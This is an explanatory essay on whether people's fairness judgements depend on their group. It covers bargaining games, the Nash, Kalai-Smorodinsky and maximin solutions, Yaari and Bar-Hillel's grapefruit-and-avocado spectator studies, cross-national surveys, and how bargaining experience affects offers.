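# Does people's sense of fair division follow their own group? Evidence from bargaining experiments

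## What is a bargaining game, and what would it mean for fairness to depend on a group?

A bargaining game is a simplified negotiation in which two people can share something of value, usually money, if they agree on how to divide it. Economists and psychologists run these games in the laboratory to see how people bargain, and some also ask the players what division would have been fair. A player's answer is a fairness judgement, as distinct from what the player offers, demands or accepts. Researchers disagree about whether these judgements express a standard that all people share or depend on the group a person belongs to.

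An experiment at the University of Michigan illustrates how fairness could depend on a group. *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) describes groups of twelve students who bargained over lottery tickets, each worth one chance in a hundred of winning $10. Partners were anonymous and changed from round to round, and everybody spent about half the rounds as player I and half as player II. The students first practised against computer opponents that pulled different groups towards different starting points, then played forty rounds for real. By the end, the median claims in one group were 6.40 tickets for player I and 3.60 for player II. In another group, with the same rules and prizes, they were 9.30 and 2.50. The students then said what they felt would be fair, and the median answers in both groups were close to the final claims: 6.05 and 3.50 in the first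 group, and 9.00 and 2.35 in the second. These two groups lie near opposite ends of the 21 in the experiment, so the gap between them is wider than most.

### Three games with ten dollars

Suppose an experimenter gives two strangers, Ann and Bob, $10 to divide. In the ultimatum game, Ann proposes a split and Bob accepts or refuses it. If she offers $3 and he accepts, she keeps $7. If he refuses, both get nothing. In the dictator game, Bob can't refuse, so he receives whatever Ann decides to give him.

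In the Nash demand game, Ann and Bob each write down how much of the $10 they want without seeing the other's demand. If they demand $6 and $4, the total is within the $10 and both get what they asked for. If they demand $6 and $5, the demands add up to more than $10 and both get nothing. The game grew out of work by the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) to study negotiation by modelling the players' steps as a game in its own right.

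The disagreement point is what each player gets if they reach no agreement. It is zero for both players in the games above, but it need not be. An outside option, which is easily confused with the disagreement point, is a payoff that a player can take by leaving the bargaining. Suppose someone else has promised Ann $4. The $4 is part of the disagreement point if she can collect it only after talks with Bob have failed, but it is an outside option if she can leave and take it at any time.

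### Why the demand game has so many equilibria

Suppose Ann demands $7 and Bob demands $3. If Ann asks for a cent more, the demands add up to $10.01 and she gets nothing. If she asks for a cent less, she gets a cent less. Bob is in the same position. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The same argument works for any pair of demands that adds up to $10, such as $5 and $5 or $9.90 and ten cents. In whole cents, there are 1,001 such pairs. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand the full $10 and get nothing, because neither can gain by lowering their demand alone. If they are self-interested, Ann and Bob each want to claim exactly what the other leaves, so self-interest by itself does not settle the split.

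Shared expectations can settle how two players divide the money. If everyone in a population expects player I to take $7, then taking $7 is the best player I can do, and letting player I have it is the best player II can do. This division is then a convention, which is one of several possible equilibria that people keep to because they expect everyone else to. Binmore and colleagues give the standard example of driving on the left in England and on the right in France. A fairness norm is a shared standard of fair division that members of a population expect one another to follow, and it could settle bargains in the same way. Binmore (2001), in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, argues that this is why humans have fairness norms.

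Nash's alternative was to relax the rule that demands must fit within the available sum. In the version that Kıbrıs (2008) describes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, demands that exceed the sum still succeed with some probability. As that probability approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches a single division. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that players respond to very small differences in their prospects.

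As Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) point out in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, the ultimatum game also has many equilibria. If Bob has resolved to refuse anything under $4, Ann does best to offer $4, and Bob loses nothing by his resolution because he never has to act on it. But if both cared only about money, Bob would not act on it, since he would rather take $1 than nothing. Ann, knowing this, would offer him the smallest coin. In the dictator game, she would keep the whole $10.

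### Five rules for choosing a division

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division from all the feasible ones. In the formulas below, x₁ and x₂ are the players' payoffs, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs if they disagree, and a₁ and a₂ are the most each could get without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement. The last column applies each rule to the Michigan game. In that game, both players got nothing if they disagreed, player I could get at most 10 tickets and player II at most 5, and the total number of tickets depended on the division.

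| Solution | In words | Formula | Tickets for I and II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | Both gain the same amount over disagreement, and as much as possible | x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂ | 4.1 and 4.1 |
| Maximin | The player with less gets as much as possible | maximise min(x₁, x₂) | 4.1 and 4.1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Both get the same fraction of their best possible gain, and as much as possible | (x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) | 6.8 and 3.4 |
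| Nash | The product of the two gains is as large as possible | maximise (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) | 8.4 and 2.9 |
| Greatest sum | The total is as large as possible | maximise x₁ + x₂ | 9.9 and 2.1 |

At the Kalai-Smorodinsky division of 6.8 and 3.4 tickets, each player gets 68 per cent of his or her maximum. The product of the two payoffs is 24.36 at the Nash division, 23.12 at the Kalai-Smorodinsky division and 20.79 at the greatest sum. The total rises from 8.2 tickets under equal gains to 12 under the greatest sum, but player II gets fewer tickets. The group that settled on 6.40 and 3.60 was close to the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, while the group at 9.30 and 2.50 was between Nash and the greatest sum, so no single rule in the table fits both groups.

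If two people are splitting $10 and get nothing if they disagree, four of the rules give them $5 each. The greatest-sum rule doesn't favor any full division, since they all add up to $10. To tell the rules apart, experimenters therefore need a lopsided set of possibilities or a lopsided disagreement point. Suppose that Ann gets $4 and Bob nothing if they fail to agree. The equal-gains, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules now give Ann $7 and Bob $3, while maximin still gives them $5 each. Kıbrıs writes the equal-gains rule as a maximin rule for gains, but the maximin rule in the table applies to final payoffs, regardless of what each player would get without an agreement.

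Maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off members of society, and the economist John Harsanyi defended the greatest sum. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that only the product rule meets four requirements: no other available outcome would make both players better off, symmetrical situations get symmetrical answers, the units used to measure each player's satisfaction make no difference, and removing options the players would not have chosen changes nothing. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the last requirement and reached a different solution. They required instead that when new possibilities open up and the other player's best possible payoff stays the same, a player should not end up with less. Nash's rule can break that condition.

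The requirement about units also matters for fairness. Kıbrıs gives the example of an imagined negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff. If an analyst doubles the numbers representing the Union's satisfaction and changes nothing else, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules leave the tariff at one half, but equal gains moves it to two thirds. Anyone who uses equal gains, maximin or the greatest sum is therefore claiming to know how one party's satisfaction compares with another's. That claim is modest when the parties are dividing lottery tickets for the same prize, but not when a farmer is bargaining with a supermarket.

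These rules do not necessarily describe fairness. Kıbrıs notes that a rule can be read either as a forecast of what bargainers will do or as the kind of advice an arbitrator gives. Nash wrote of "fair bargains", but his argument is about what two rational people of equal bargaining skill could each expect to get. Under his rule, the person with the better fallback gets a larger share, and people disagree about whether that is just or something fairness should correct.

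### Whose group?

The words "own group" can refer to a playing group, a side or a social group, and these lead to different predictions.

A playing group is the set of people who bargain with one another in one experimental session. If judgements of fairness follow the playing group, they can differ between two sessions with identical rules, while people within each session broadly agree, whatever their role. These judgements should also depend on experience, because somebody who has not yet played has no group practice to go by.

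A side consists of everyone with the same role or interest, such as buyers or plaintiffs. If judgements of fairness followed the side, people within a session would disagree, with buyers calling a low price fair and sellers a high one, and the same disagreement would recur across sessions. Psychologists call this a self-serving bias, a tendency to judge as fair what benefits oneself or one's side. A natural test is to compare stakeholders, whose own payoffs depend on the division, with spectators, who judge it without gaining or losing by it. Students in the Michigan game had little reason for a self-serving bias, because one who favoured player I would have profited in half the rounds and lost in the other half.

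Members of a social group share an identity, either a real one such as nationality or a label that an experimenter assigns. People might bring their society's standards into the laboratory, in which case differences between societies should appear in the first round, before the players have formed habits. Or they might apply one standard to fellow members and another to outsiders, so that whether they call a $7 and $3 split fair depends on which group the person getting the $3 belongs to. Some norms also assign unequal shares by group membership, and *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices* cites evidence that such norms persist. People who get the smaller share under such a norm may themselves call it fair, whereas a self-serving bias would lead them to call it unfair.

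Outside the laboratory, these groups overlap. Union negotiators form a side, and they may well share a class or region. After twenty years of annual talks, they and the managers they bargain with are also something like a playing group.

### Judgements, offers and refusals

Researchers measure fairness by what people say is fair, what they offer, and what they refuse. These measures can disagree. Suppose one proposer in the ultimatum game thinks an even split is fair but offers $3 because he expects responders to accept it. Another thinks $3 is fair but offers $5 because she worries that responders would refuse a lower offer. A researcher who judged by the offers alone would mistake each proposer's view of fairness for the other's.

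The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, but not the wish to look decent in front of the experimenter. Refusals are no easier to interpret. A responder who turns down $2 may think the split unjust, dislike having less than somebody else, or want to pay back an unkind act. Isoni and colleagues list several such motives, including guilt at letting others down, and add that an even split may attract people merely because it is an obvious point of agreement. Acceptance is even weaker evidence of what a responder considers fair, because a person can find $2 insulting and still prefer it to nothing.

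Stated judgements avoid these strategic complications, but players have nothing at stake when they give them. Binmore warns that what people say about their motives is often "absurdly at variance" with their behaviour. A player may also take "fair" to mean "normal around here", and so report a convention without endorsing it. This matters for the Michigan students because their final claims are not evidence of a moral view. In an equilibrium it pays to go along with the others, whatever one thinks of the outcome. Any evidence of a moral view must therefore come from the students' stated judgements, and its strength depends on how well they understood the question.

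### What a fixed evolved trait might be

Many writers hold that evolution gave human beings a sense of fairness. Variation between groups looks like an objection, and how serious it is depends on what evolution is supposed to have fixed. Machery and Mallon, in *Evolution of Morality*, distinguish three versions of the broader claim that morality evolved. They find two fairly well supported but of little philosophical consequence, and the strong version unsupported. For fairness in bargaining, evolution might have given people a fixed idea of the right split, a fixed capacity with settings that vary locally, or a general ability to learn.

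The strongest view is that people inherit an idea of the right split. In its simplest form, that idea is equality, and *On the evolutionary origins of equity* notes that several evolutionary models equate fairness with equal shares. In a subtler form, people inherit a fixed rule, and the shares it gives vary with the situation. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews a theory by André and colleagues that the moral sense computes a generalised version of the Nash solution in every cooperative encounter. This theory allows unequal shares where people have unequal fallbacks. But two groups with the same options and the same disagreement point should still reach the same judgement, and the Michigan groups did not. A defender could reply that a short computer game with lottery tickets is unlikely to trigger an instinct that evolved to protect reputations.

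A weaker view is that people inherit a capacity for fairness and their society determines how they apply it. In Binmore's version, gains are fair when they are proportional to the parties' worthiness, g₁/w₁ = g₂/w₂, so if custom counts one person as twice as worthy as another, a gain of $9 is divided into $6 and $3. He believes that this procedure is biologically hardwired, but that the weights used among strangers are a social convention, which can change with the context and over time. Others apply the idea to norms of every kind. According to *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central idea in the field is that the mind contains a "norm system", a set of mechanisms dedicated to norms. On this view, it would be surprising to find a population with no fairness norms, but not to find that those norms vary between groups.

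It is also possible that evolution supplied nothing specific to fairness. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that the inherited part of people's ability to follow norms consists of general processes that "do many jobs in many species". In her account, each generation of children builds the specialised part, which lets people understand and discuss rules, anew through dealings with other people. Fairness norms would then vary as widely as the experience that teaches them, within any limits set by learning and the game's incentives. Heyes and the defenders of an inherited norm system both expect groups to differ in what they call fair, so a difference between two groups of students cannot show which account is right. Evidence about how children acquire norms bears on that dispute more directly.

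## What do people with nothing at stake call a just division?

Spectators have no payoff to defend, and in most questionnaire studies they have no local practice to copy, because they have not bargained with one another. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) reports one of the first such studies in economics. Most of the respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980. They were mostly native-born Israelis aged 18 to 23, and over half had done military service. Each applicant had five minutes to answer one extra question at the end of the entrance examination.

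### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

Jones and Smith are to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either. Each man wants the fruit only to get as much of the vitamin as possible. They cannot trade afterwards. What division would be just?

Splitting both fruits evenly is wasteful, because Jones's six avocados do nothing for him. If Smith gets all the avocados and Jones gets g grapefruit, Jones absorbs 100g milligrams and Smith absorbs 1,200 − 50g. Each man absorbs 800 milligrams when Jones gets eight grapefruit. Of 163 respondents, 82 per cent chose this division. Some said how they would divide the fruit, and others said how Jones and Smith would divide it if both wanted to be just, but the two groups' answers hardly differed.

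If both men get nothing when they disagree, maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also give Jones eight grapefruit. The Nash and greatest-sum rules give him all twelve, because going from eight to twelve raises the total from 1,600 to 1,800 milligrams and the product of the two men's amounts from 640,000 to 720,000. Only 2 per cent of respondents chose that division. If disagreement instead leaves the men with an even split of both fruits, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give Jones nine grapefruit, which 8 per cent chose.

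To separate maximin from Kalai-Smorodinsky, Yaari and Bar-Hillel changed the problem so that Smith absorbed only 20 milligrams of the vitamin per fruit instead of 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still gives Jones eight grapefruit, since each man then gets two thirds of the most he could have. Maximin gives Jones only four, so that both men absorb 400 milligrams. Among 146 new respondents, 82 per cent again chose the maximin division, and 7 per cent chose the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. Most respondents were therefore willing to halve Jones's share because Smith absorbed less from each fruit.

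This willingness fell when Smith absorbed only 9.1 milligrams per fruit. Equal amounts then meant leaving Jones with two grapefruit and giving both men about 200 milligrams. Of 52 respondents, 38 per cent chose this. It was still the most popular answer, but the other 62 per cent all gave Jones at least six grapefruit. The size of Jones's loss relative to Smith's gain may explain the change. Jones loses 100 milligrams with each grapefruit moved to Smith, while Smith gains 50 in the original problem, 20 in the next and 9.1 in the last. Most respondents would accept a loss five times as large as the gain, but not one eleven times as large. With only 52 people in the last group, it's hard to say exactly where between those ratios equal amounts lose majority support.

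### The same numbers with a different reason

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then kept the numbers but changed what they stood for. In the tastes version, Jones detests avocados but likes grapefruit and will pay up to $1.00 a pound for them. Smith likes both fruits equally and will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. The men are in the same income-tax bracket. In the beliefs version, Jones thinks that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none, while Smith thinks that each contains 50. Nobody knows the true amounts.

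The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division. The units are milligrams in the needs version, cents of willingness to pay in the tastes version, and milligrams by each man's estimate in the beliefs version.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Units for Jones and Smith | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 and 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
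| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 and 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 and 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 and 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 and 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

When the difference was one of taste, only 28 per cent equalised the two men's benefits, while 35 per cent chose the greatest sum. When Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered the price Smith would pay to $0.20, support for equal benefits fell to 6 per cent among 102 new respondents, and support for the greatest sum rose to 47 per cent. Respondents had given Smith extra fruit for his poor digestion, but not for his weaker liking for fruit. It is less clear that they wanted to punish him for it, because the share who gave Jones at least eight grapefruit fell from 87 to 75 per cent.

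People answered the beliefs version differently. Half equalised the two men's benefits, but a third split both fruits evenly. A good argument for the even split is that the fruits' actual vitamin content is the same for both men, so nothing about Jones and Smith justifies treating them differently. On the other hand, both men would prefer a division in which Smith has all the avocados and Jones has nine grapefruit.

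Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider the reply that a conscientious Jones would turn down this exchange. Jones thinks avocados are worthless, so he would calculate that the exchange cuts Smith's intake from 600 milligrams to 300. Smith would calculate that it cuts Jones's intake from 600 to 450. But it is doubtful that Jones has any duty to protect Smith from an opinion Jones considers silly.

The popular answer, 800 milligrams each, is odd because it equates an amount that Jones believes in with an amount that Smith believes in, and the two beliefs can't both be true. Even among 44 professional economists and graduate students who had several weeks to think about the problem, more than half chose it.

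To remove the issue of waste, Yaari and Bar-Hillel wrote a problem about an inheritance. Jacob leaves his estate to his sons Reuben and Simeon, and his friend Laban must decide how to split it. The estate is worth $1,000, but Reuben is sure that it is worth $1,200 and Simeon that it is worth $800. The brothers are not on speaking terms, so neither will learn what the other got. Laban can give them $500 each, or he can give Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each believes he has received exactly half. Of 62 people, this time from lecture audiences, 52 per cent chose the equal amounts and 48 per cent the unequal ones, a difference of about two people. Yaari and Bar-Hillel suggest calling the equal amounts "justice done" and the unequal ones "justice seen".

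### Why a rule about utilities is not enough

A utility is a number that measures how well off an outcome leaves someone. Maximin and the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and greatest-sum rules each pick one pair from all the pairs of utilities that the available goods could produce, and the just division is the one that produces that pair. The possible pairs are identical in the needs and tastes versions, so any such rule must give the same division in both. But respondents' answers to the two versions were very different, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. No single rule based only on utilities can therefore describe what these people thought just.

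Yaari and Bar-Hillel argue that this problem is hard to fix by using one rule for needs and another for tastes, because real cases seldom come with such labels. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a sculptor's art requires very expensive materials, and that requirement could be a need, a taste or something to do with productivity.

In another problem, both differences were needs. Jones now needs vitamin F, which only the grapefruit contain, but his body needs half a milligram of vitamin G to use each milligram of vitamin F. Smith needs only vitamin G, which only the avocados contain. Each fruit holds 100 milligrams of its vitamin. The possible pairs of utilities are the same as in the original needs problem, but only 37 per cent of 110 respondents chose a utility of 800 for each man, compared with 82 per cent before. Another 38 per cent chose 1,200 for Jones and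 600 for Smith, which only 2 per cent had chosen in the original problem.

One possible reason is how the fruit is divided. To get 800 each, Jones needs eight grapefruit and four avocados and Smith needs eight avocados, which leaves four grapefruit that benefit nobody. To get 1,200 and 600, Jones takes all the grapefruit, which Smith has no use for, and they split the avocados evenly. People who dislike waste, or who want to halve the thing both men need, could easily prefer the second division. A list of utilities shows neither the waste nor the even split. Yaari and Bar-Hillel accidentally left one of the original five options off the new list, but this is a small flaw in the comparison because only 8 per cent had chosen that option in the original problem.

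A defender of maximin or the greatest sum could still say that the units are wrong. The price a man will pay for a grapefruit may be a poor measure of his enjoyment, and a milligram of vitamin F may not do Jones as much good as a milligram of vitamin G does Smith. This defence doesn't work for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, which recommend the same division whatever the units. Support for the Nash division still varied, from 2 per cent in the needs problem to 35 per cent in the tastes problem and 38 per cent in the two-vitamin problem. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, the figures were 82, 28 and 37 per cent.

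This evidence concerns what people think is just. A utilitarian, who believes that the division with the greatest total benefit is right, can answer that the applicants were mistaken. Yaari and Bar-Hillel accepted that a good enough theory should eventually override some intuitions, but they thought the study of justice was still very far from that point.

### Shares in proportion to what?

A looser rule, that rewards should be proportional to some quality of the people who receive them, might be consistent with these results. A follow-up paper, *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel and Yaari, 1992), tested this rule. The sociologist George Homans had written it as P₁/P₂ = R₁/R₂, where P is how highly each person rates on the quality and R is the person's reward. It has the same form as Binmore's idea that gains are fair when they match people's worthiness.

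Most respondents wanted to allocate in proportion to need, but only a minority wanted to allocate in proportion to beliefs. When the recipients differed in need, respondents gave the larger share to the person who got less out of each fruit. When the recipients differed in taste, the respondents who took this into account gave it to the person who got more out of each fruit. The formula fits all these answers only because it doesn't specify P, and Bar-Hillel concludes that it is very hard to make the formula more specific without adding special clauses for each kind of case.

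Nobody in these problems had grown the fruit. When people have produced what is being divided, there are other reasons to favor one division over another. *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice* (Schokkaert and Overlaet, 1989) used a similar questionnaire about production and found that respondents regarded differences in effort as the main justification for inequality. *The Talent Paradox* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans and found that they accepted inequality caused by talent more than inequality caused by luck, even though nobody earns an inborn talent. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much control respondents thought people had over each.

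### Can answers like these be trusted?

The simplest objection is that the questions were hypothetical. Yaari and Bar-Hillel concede that they have no evidence that respondents would divide real fruit the same way. They reply that the results held across different settings and kinds of people, and that if people's judgements did differ from their behaviour, the judgements should matter more to a study of justice.

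In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) tested the effect of real consequences. They showed 1,602 American adults pairs of people, described by gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and earnings. Respondents used a slider to divide each pair's combined earnings between the two people. For one randomly chosen group, everything was hypothetical. The researchers told the other group that one of the people was real, and that a randomly chosen respondent's decision would set that person's pay for a month, anywhere from $500 to $5,700.

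The two groups answered almost identically. On the five questions that all respondents answered, the average gap between the two people's earnings differed by only $8 to $264 between the groups, and none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hufe and Weishaar offered $5 for identifying the real person, only about 5 per cent succeeded, which is no better than guessing. Respondents therefore couldn't have given more thought to the one question that counted than to the others. When people answered some questions again after a week, the average correlation between their old and new answers was 0.56, which suggests that their views are fairly stable, with a good deal of noise.

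The experiment is good evidence that hypothetical questions are of some use. However, only one respondent's decision would count, so each person in that group had very little chance of affecting anybody's pay. Respondents who realised this might have treated the task as nearly hypothetical too.

Another worry about the 1984 study is that respondents chose from a fixed list. They could write in a different division, but hardly anyone did. Yaari and Bar-Hillel have a good reply, because when they once printed an unsuitable list by accident, most respondents proposed a division that was not on it. People were evidently willing to reject the list when they disliked it.

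How the options were presented may matter more. The list gave the milligrams for each man as well as the number of fruits, so respondents could easily spot a matching pair such as 800 and 800. Someone sitting an entrance examination might well take that for the correct answer. Yaari and Bar-Hillel admit that the setting may have encouraged people to solve a puzzle rather than judge what was just, but they report that relaxed lecture audiences gave similar answers. Their results also count against this concern, because when Smith absorbed 9.1 milligrams per fruit, the list still included a matching pair and most people chose a different option.

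### Does it matter who the spectator is?

The 1984 study shows that judgements of fairness depend on why two people differ. It does not show that they depend on the respondent's own group, because no respondent stood to gain from any answer and none of the problems varied what a group would get. The respondents were all applicants from much the same population, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel assigned the problems among them arbitrarily, so group membership can't explain why they answered differently about needs than about tastes.

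The study does show that people can largely agree about fairness without having played together. The 82 per cent of applicants who chose the same division had not picked up the habit during an experiment. They may have shared an intuition common to all humans, or one they learned growing up in Israel. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention that economists and economics graduate students in the United States and Israel gave almost identical answers to the needs problem, but these people had similar training, so their agreement is weak evidence about the two countries.

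Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007), in *Allocating an indivisible good*, compared spectators from different countries by giving a questionnaire to 178 first-year university students in Belgium, 177 in Burkina Faso and 403 in Indonesia. In one problem, three farmers receive a free plough that only one of them can use. It could add 120 kilograms to John's harvest, 60 to Peter's or 30 to Mark's. John was the choice of 99 per cent of the Belgians, 98 per cent of the Burkinese and 94 per cent of the Indonesians. The students then had to say how the farmers should share the extra harvest.

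One standard of fairness is that nobody should prefer another person's position to his own. Suppose John keeps the plough and pays t kilograms to each of the others. If Peter took over the plough and paid the same compensation, he would keep 60 − 2t kilograms, so he has no reason to envy John if t is at least 20. John has no reason to envy the others if t is at most 40. Another standard is that nobody should get more than he could have produced with the plough himself, which limits Mark to 30 kilograms. Any payment from 20 to 30 kilograms satisfies both standards.

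In a second version of the problem, Peter could produce 90 kilograms and Mark 24. Peter now envies John unless the payment is at least 30, but Mark could not have produced that much. A majority of the students supported the no-envy standard, but only a small majority did when the two standards conflicted in this way.

The students agreed about who should have the plough, but they gave weight to different reasons when they shared out the harvest. The Belgians were the most inclined towards equal shares, the Burkinese gave a lot of weight to innate capacities, and the Indonesians focused on actual production. These may be national differences, but the Burkinese students were in a law faculty and the others were in business faculties.

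*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, supports the same conclusion. The source of an inequality mattered substantially more to people than the cost of reducing it. But views on whether inequality caused by luck is fair differed between countries. Meritocrats, who accept inequality due to performance but not luck, were most common in the West. Many countries also had substantial shares of libertarians, who accept both kinds of inequality, and egalitarians, who accept neither.

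According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the published version, participants decided on bonuses for real online workers, which could depend on performance or on a lottery. In China and India, most people opposed redistributing what others had gained by chance. Spectators in different societies can therefore disagree about whether the same reason justifies an inequality.

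Spectators also differ within a country. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, found that American MBA students were less likely than the broader population to be strict meritocrats. The students also reduced redistribution far more than representative samples of Americans do when it was costly. Business schools might teach these attitudes or attract people who already hold them, and this kind of comparison cannot show which.

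People with no money at stake may still give answers that reflect their interests. Hufe and Weishaar report that the choices of different groups in their American sample were consistent with self-serving bias, though they designed the survey to test a method and treat this result as only suggestive. A graduate who says a stranger's degree deserves higher pay gains nothing from the answer, but the same principle would justify the graduate's own salary.

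## Does experience of bargaining change what people offer, refuse and call fair?

People who bargain for money, unlike those who judge a division on paper, find out what others will accept. Since the 1980s economists have argued about how this affects their sense of fairness. The argument began with an ultimatum experiment by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Pairs of players who were new to the game divided 4 or 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the most common offer was half the money, which 7 of the 21 proposers chose. The average offer was 37 per cent, and nobody offered one mark or less.

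In a second session a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half. Offers moved towards what self-interest predicts, but not very far. Responders refused 5 of the 21 offers, so proposers had little reason to go lower. Practice may not explain the whole change, because people also had a week to think or talk to friends. In later ultimatum experiments too, proposers have generally offered far more than the smallest coin, although the amounts differ between societies.

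### A second round

*Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1985) challenged the conclusion that game theory cannot predict how people bargain. The experiment added a second round, in which the players swap roles and the sum is smaller. Suppose Ann proposes a split of $10. If Bob refuses, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and Bob makes the proposal. If both care only about money, Ann would accept a cent in the second round, so Bob can get almost $2.50 by refusing her first offer. Ann should therefore offer him about $2.50 at the start and keep about $7.50. Game theorists call this reasoning from the last move to the first backward induction. A player who believed in equal shares would still offer $5.

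Players divided the money less evenly in the two-round game than in the one-round game. Binmore and his co-authors took this to mean that an even split is a first guess. According to Zwick and Mak's *Gaming with Fairness*, Binmore's group holds that people facing a new problem choose equal division because it is an obvious and acceptable compromise, and that they keep to such rules of thumb while the results satisfy them. In this account, people start to use whatever advantages the game gives them if they have enough practice and enough money at stake to understand its structure.

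Güth disagreed, writing in a paper with Reinhard Tietz that the game-theoretic prediction "loses all its predictive power when its payoff implications become socially unacceptable". Critics also objected that the 1985 instructions urged subjects to maximise their winnings. Someone who would otherwise have offered half might have taken this as a request to stop being fair. This is a good objection if the experiment is meant to show what people want from a bargain. It matters less for testing whether they can work out their strategic position, since telling people to win as much as possible doesn't explain how to do it.

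Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel, in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, repeated the two-round game and also found that players did not split the money evenly. They then tried longer games, in which the most common opening offer equalled the sum available in the second round. Backward induction recommends that offer in a two-round game but not in a longer one. Suppose Ann and Bob have a third round worth $1, in which Ann proposes again. She can expect nearly all of that dollar, so in the second round Bob has to leave her $1 of the $2.50 and can keep only $1.50. Ann's best opening offer is now about $1.50, but a player who looks only one round ahead would still offer $2.50. The players in the 1985 experiment may therefore have been using a simple rule that happened to give the right answer.

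Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, found that backward induction with purely monetary motives predicted very little. The player who moved first had an advantage whether or not the theory predicted one. Many responders refused an offer and then proposed something worse for themselves. In the example with $10 and $2.50, Bob would do this by turning down $3 and then asking for $2. Ochs and Roth found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from earlier experiments, and suggested that motives other than money might explain why those experiments had led to contradictory conclusions.

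A responder who makes such a counterproposal may have forgotten that the sum would shrink. But if he understood the game, he gave up money to avoid a division he disliked. Zwick and Mak point out that Ochs and Roth thought people dislike being treated unfairly, but did not conclude from this behavior that bargainers try to be fair. Ochs and Roth thought both sides look for the lowest offer a responder will accept.

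### When players learn to use an advantage

Later experiments showed that small changes in the rules can determine whether experience leads people away from equality. Zwick and Mak review several in which players took turns making offers with no fixed last round. In one, Eythan Weg and colleagues had players bargain over 60 Israeli shekels, and each refusal reduced the value of any eventual agreement. In one condition, the money kept 90 per cent of its value from round to round for the first player and 50 per cent for the second. In theory, the first player should have received 91 per cent of the shekels in this condition, and 18 per cent when the two rates were reversed. The actual offers followed the opposite pattern, and the players who should have been strongest got the smallest shares. They showed no sign of learning to do better. A model in which the two players end up with equal amounts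 of money fitted the results well.

In a similar experiment by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues, each refusal cost the players a fixed amount instead. With 30 shekels to divide, one player might lose 0.1 shekels per round and the other 2.5. Theory predicts that the player with the lower cost will take everything if they move first. As players gained experience, those with low costs generally got what the theory predicted.

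Weg and Zwick then tested whether a right to walk out would make a difference. Their players divided $20, and each round of delay cost one of them $2 and the other 10 cents. In half the games, a player could also quit, which left both with only the costs they had already run up. A player can never gain by quitting, so in theory the option should not affect the result. But by the third time they played, players with the low cost who moved first got at least 80 per cent of the money in 59 per cent of the games without the option and in none of the games with it. The players with high costs quit in only 4 of 108 games, so the possibility that they might quit was enough to restrain their opponents.

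Zwick and Mak conclude that the same person can be ruthless in one game and fair-minded in another. The stronger player tends to press an advantage, the weaker player tends to resist, and appeals to fairness can be a bargaining tactic. This fits the quitting experiment well.

Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, give another reason why experience changes so little in the ultimatum game. Any split can be an equilibrium, so a group that starts with a generous norm has little reason to leave it. The paper describes a computer simulation of people dividing $40, in which more successful strategies gradually spread. It began near an equilibrium in which proposers kept $7 and eventually reached one in which they kept $30, but it took about 5,000 rounds before it had moved much from its starting point. Experimenters commonly regard about ten rounds as ample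 time for learning. Stable behaviour in the laboratory therefore need not come from a strong taste for fairness. This also makes the ultimatum game a poor way to settle the dispute, because both sides can expect behaviour to change very little.

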